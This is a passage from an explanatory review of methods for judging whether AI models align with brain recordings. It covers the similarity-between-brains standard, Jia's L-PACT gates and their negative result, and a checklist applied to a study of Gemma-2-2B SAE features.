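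The statistical part is too easy to pass in a small study. With three people there are only three distances in each set, and the lowest p-value an exact two-sided rank-sum test can produce is 0.10. At the usual threshold of 0.05, even a terrible model would meet the first condition. The verdict would then depend on the difference in means, for which the definition sets no limit. The distances between people also aren't independent, because each person contributes to several of them. For this reason, Höfling and colleagues calculated their uncertainty as if they had ten observations, although they had sampled 50 pairs from ten people. A sounder rule would set a limit in advance on how much further a model may be from people than people are from each other, and require enough data to rule out a larger gap.

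Both sets of distances also need a correction for noise. When the measure is a correlation based on regression, Feather and colleagues divide it by $\sqrt{r_{\text{map}} \times r_{\text{resp}}}$. Here $r_{\text{map}}$ is the agreement between predictions fitted on two halves of the trials, and $r_{\text{resp}}$ is the agreement between the recorded responses in the two halves. If these are 0.81 and 0.36, a raw correlation of 0.27 becomes 0.27 / 0.54 = 0.50. (The full method also adjusts for the fact that each half has fewer trials.)

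### How close current models come

Feather and colleagues summarise results from earlier studies, several of them their own. The best models reach about 90 per cent of the similarity between brains for the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, for human fMRI responses to natural stimuli, and for the visual cortex of mice. They also come close in the medial entorhinal cortex of rodents, which is involved in navigation. They fall well short in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates and in the human auditory cortex, and they haven't reached the standard for language. Feather and colleagues mostly describe these results as percentages or gaps rather than as outcomes of the test in their definition, and 90 per cent could be a pass or a failure depending on how much individuals vary.

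No model is indistinguishable from a whole person, since models still behave differently from people in many ways. A model that greatly exceeded human ability would also fail the test, because its ability would distinguish it from people. The test therefore measures similarity to people rather than capability. Feather and colleagues accept that artificial systems may surpass the brain.

The standard also depends on the quality of the data. *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain* (2025) applied the test to recordings of mice touching objects with their whiskers. The similarity between each mouse and the other mice, pooled, averaged just 0.175. The models received six stimuli, which give representational similarity analysis (RSA) 15 pairs to compare. Even if a model matched the 0.175 score, that would reveal little about how mice process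 touch.

Feather and colleagues regard such cases as a fault of the dataset. They point out that in mouse visual cortex, the estimated similarity between animals approaches 1 as the number of recorded neurons grows. Much of what looks like individual variation may therefore come from recording too few neurons.

A model can even resemble each person more than people resemble one another. Suppose everyone's response to a set of stimuli is the sum of a shared part with a variance of 1 and an individual part, including noise, with a variance of 3. Two people's responses then correlate at 1/4, or 0.25. A model that reproduces only the shared part correlates with each person at $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.50, although it captures none of their individual differences. Most researchers would call that a success, but the model would not meet a strict reading of the definition, because its distances from people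 follow a different distribution than the distances between people.

Averaging other people's recordings before the comparison raises the standard. In the same example, the average of nine people's recordings correlates with the tenth person's at 0.43, so a model that scored 0.30 would beat the pairwise standard but fall short of the averaged one. Höfling and colleagues calculated both standards for their video data and found that the averaged one was substantially higher. They suggest it may be the more meaningful target because noise affects it less.

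Passing the test also doesn't rule out the false explanations that control features are meant to catch. Two listeners' brain responses are similar partly because both follow the loudness and rhythm of the same recording. A model that tracked only those properties could partly meet the standard without representing any language.

### L-PACT

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (May 2026), Jia introduced a four-gate procedure built around controls, called L-PACT, for "Language Predictive, Alignment-pattern, Causal, and Turing-bounded Test".

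| Gate | What a model must do |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Predict new recordings better than simple features and better than the best control |
| Relational pattern | Match a brain site's pattern of similarity to all the other sites, more closely than any control does |
| Mechanism stripping | Lose accuracy when one kind of information is removed, mainly for the brain responses that should depend on it |
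| Reliability | Keep an advantage over controls that is large enough relative to the agreement between brain recordings |

Each gate is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, as are two further conditions: surviving the controls ($c$) and replicating across people or recording runs ($\rho$). The verdict is the product

$$G = g_1\, g_2\, g_3\, g_4\, c\, \rho$$

so a single failure gives zero, and excellent prediction can't compensate for it. Despite the word "Causal", the stripping gate changes only the features that go into the regression. Jia acknowledges that this is not an intervention on a brain.

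Jia applied L-PACT to six language models, the largest of which was Qwen3-1.7B, and three collections of brain recordings. Brain Treebank and Podcast ECoG were recorded with electrodes in or on the brain, and MEG-MASC with MEG. The controls included the model's own features shifted in time, random numbers that varied as smoothly as the real features, and features from text with shuffled word order. The final analysis had 146 cases, each a combination such as one model, one kind of information and one group of brain sites, and none of them passed any gate.

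Looser standards would have produced many apparent successes. For example, 1,224 of 2,304 comparisons of relational patterns showed a positive similarity between model and brain, but in every one of them the best control scored at least as high.

A procedure that rejects everything might be unable to detect alignment, so Jia also ran positive controls. Artificial data with a known signal passed all four gates. In Brain Treebank, Jia put a brain recording in the model's place and compared it with a recording from another run. It passed the relational gate on all nine summary measures. In Podcast ECoG, Jia compared recordings from different people, and they passed on none of the nine. Because human brain recordings failed this gate too, the language models' failure on the Podcast ECoG data is much less informative. Jia did not run real brain recordings through the prediction or stripping gates.

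### How much the negative result shows

The main weakness of the result is that the models' features barely predicted the recordings. Of the 138 prediction results measured as correlations, only 35 were above zero, while even useless features should score above zero roughly half the time. In the stripping analysis, the intact features' scores averaged 0.021 for Brain Treebank, −0.0001 for MEG-MASC and −0.014 for Podcast ECoG.

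Jia labels all 146 cases "control-explained", but when a model has no positive score, there is nothing for a control to explain. The stripping results have the same problem. For MEG-MASC, removing information lowered the average score from about zero to −0.105, and the drop was much the same whichever kind of information was removed. Because the prediction was not successful before anything was removed, the drop can't show which information supported it.

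The positive controls don't show that L-PACT can detect a signal of realistic size. The artificial signal was so strong that the model features predicted it at 0.99. The margins for real signals were tiny. Speech loudness, which certainly affects the brain, correlated with the MEG recordings at only 0.027 and beat its best control by 0.003. Implanting an artificial signal with a correlation of, say, 0.05 would be a much better test.

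The rule for controls is also strict. A model had to beat the best of up to eight controls, chosen after their scores were known. With eight controls, if all nine sets of features were equally good and differed only by chance, the model would come first one time in nine, and a model with a small real advantage would still often lose. Some controls also keep real information, as when text with shuffled word order still contains the words. When Jia repeated the analysis with the average of the three best controls as the standard, 25 of 414 prediction results and 435 of 2,304 relational results passed, but still no case passed every gate.

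The 146 cases also amount to less evidence than they appear to. MEG-MASC supplied 134 of them and all the relational results for the models. After the requirements for complete data were applied, each dataset had only one independent unit for the model results, so the study can't estimate how those results vary between people. Jia also used stored, processed data without extracting the features again, so an earlier processing error could have affected every gate. Jia did the whole analysis alone, and no other team has yet tested the many choices of threshold and control on new data.

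Jia appropriately limits the conclusion to the data and models analysed. The result is weak evidence that these models lack brain alignment, and almost no evidence about larger ones. L-PACT is more useful as a list of requirements, especially if a person's brain can meet them.

### Choices that decide the verdict

Judging alignment requires choosing which brain areas and tasks to include. Feather and colleagues accept tests of single areas as a step towards a model of the whole brain, but if a model passes a test on visual cortex responses to short videos, the result supports a claim only about visual cortex and similar videos. Testing one area at a time can also hide differences between models.

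Höfling and colleagues compare patterns of similarity across brain areas, which can reveal such differences. Suppose activity in one person's V1, the first visual area, has a similarity of 1.0 to another person's V1 and of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 to three other areas. For the same four areas, model X scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, while model Y scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The models tie on V1, but X's pattern correlates with the brain's at 0.99 and Y's at −0.23. In the real data, people's patterns agreed closely with one another, and no model's pattern agreed with them as closely. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the best ordinary scores, did poorly on this comparison in most areas.

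Whether a model passes can depend on the measure. In the same study, the best models were generally as similar to brains as brains were to each other when measured by linear prediction, but showed no sign of this when measured by RSA. Feather and colleagues recommend using several measures, each of which defines its own version of the test. Using several makes it harder to optimise a model for a single score, but it also lets researchers pick whichever measure their model passes. Researchers should therefore name their measures before seeing the results and report the results for all of them.

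One way to choose a mapping is to use the strictest one that works between individuals, as *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* proposes. The paper's simulations treated networks with the same design but different random starting values as individuals. Soft matching, which is very strict, was poor both at matching the same layer across networks and at telling different layers apart. A very flexible mapping matched the same layers well but made different layers harder to tell apart. A mapping that accounted for the networks' activation function gave the best results.

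The paper also recommends mapping in both directions, because a model that contained everything in a brain area and much more would predict the area perfectly, but the area couldn't predict the model.

A single pass-or-fail verdict is easy to report but discards information. If a truly aligned model had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of L-PACT's six conditions independently, it would meet all six only 26 per cent of the time. Jia accepts that the all-or-nothing rule can turn partial evidence into a negative verdict, but defends it as a standard for strong claims. For most purposes, a profile of the separate results is better because it shows which claims have support and what to test next.

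Because people vary, researchers have to decide whom a model should resemble. A model of what people have in common should be judged against an average, while a model meant to guide one patient's brain implant has to fit that patient. If people solve a task with different strategies, the average may not describe any of them. Feather and colleagues suggest a stricter standard for models meant to explain individual differences, under which versions trained from different random starting values should vary as much as people do.

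### A checklist for the four claims

The table lists the evidence that would support each of the four claims in a roadmap to brain–AI alignment. Before the analysis, researchers should write down the brain area, the task, the measures and the smallest difference that would matter.

| Claim | Required evidence | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts brain responses better than control features do | Better prediction of whole new stories or runs, in most participants | Position, word rate, word frequency and sound; an untrained copy of the model | Adding the model to the control features brings no improvement |
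| The model and the brain share features | A named feature predicts the same responses in new people and new material, and recurs when the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is retrained | Stimuli that separate the feature from what usually accompanies it; an SAE with near-random directions | The response follows the accompanying property, or the feature disappears after retraining |
| They share a mechanism, at a stated level of detail | Changing corresponding parts has matching effects in both | A rival mechanism that uses the same features but predicts different effects | The brain's responses fit the rival better |
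| The likeness affects behaviour or safety | Changing the likeness changes the named behaviour, including in new situations | The same training with shuffled recordings; the best method that uses no brain data | Shuffled recordings work as well, or behaviour changes while the likeness doesn't |

Similarity between brains shows how much of the achievable match a model has reached. It should be considered alongside the evidence on prediction and features, but it can't replace the controls.

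A later claim can hold even if an earlier one fails. For instance, training on brain recordings could make a model more honest without giving it a human mechanism, so failure on mechanism wouldn't show whether the model is safe. This is another reason to report a profile.

### The checklist applied to one study

Lepori and colleagues used the SAE features of Gemma-2-2B to predict responses to sentences. Their study is a good example because it is more careful than most. They didn't set out to test the claims about mechanism and behaviour, so the lack of evidence on those claims is not a flaw in the study.

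| Requirement | What the study did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of new material | Held out sentences, and whole stories in one replication | Met |
| Advantage over control features | Beat features from mismatched sentences, and beat surprisal in temporal regions; no untrained model or sound features | Partly met |
| Same features in new people and material | Feature lists transferred between people; the contrast between frontal and temporal regions recurred in two other datasets; no test of the "people" profile on new sentences | Partly met |
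| Comparison with other brains | Used agreement between participants as the ceiling in one replication | Partly met |
| Same features after retraining the SAE | Used one ready-made SAE of each type | Untested |
| Separation of features from what accompanies them | Used a varied set of sentences, not ones designed for this purpose | Untested |
| Shared mechanism | Did not intervene on the model or the brain | Untested |
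| Effect on behaviour or safety | Did not change the model | Untested |

The design rules out some common confounds. Every sentence in the main experiment had the same number of words, and the sentences appeared in shuffled order, so neither length in words nor position in a passage can explain the predictions. In the replication with stories, Lepori and colleagues excluded the first 100 seconds of each story from scoring because brain signals often drift at the start of a recording. They also included a control with shifted timing.

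The verdict on control features is still only "partly met", because one of the most frequently selected features tracked a sentence's token count, and so whether it contained rare words. Adding word frequency and recording length as predictors would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from content.

When Lepori and colleagues transferred features from one person to another, they kept only the features and their signs and fitted new weights for the second person. The transfer score therefore shows that the same features, with the same signs, are useful for both people, not how closely their brain responses agree.

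Researchers could use the existing recordings to check whether Gemma's activations are as similar to each participant's brain activity as the other seven participants' activity is. They could measure similarity with both RSA and a mapping in each direction. The eight participants make 28 pairs of brains to compare, and the repeated sentences would allow a correction for noise.

Retraining the SAE from several starting points needs no new brain data either, but testing the "people" feature properly does. Lepori and colleagues suggest designing sentences to activate chosen groups of voxels. Some of these sentences could mention people without emotions or relationships, and others could mention emotions without people. If the voxels responded only to the emotions, the "people" label would be wrong.
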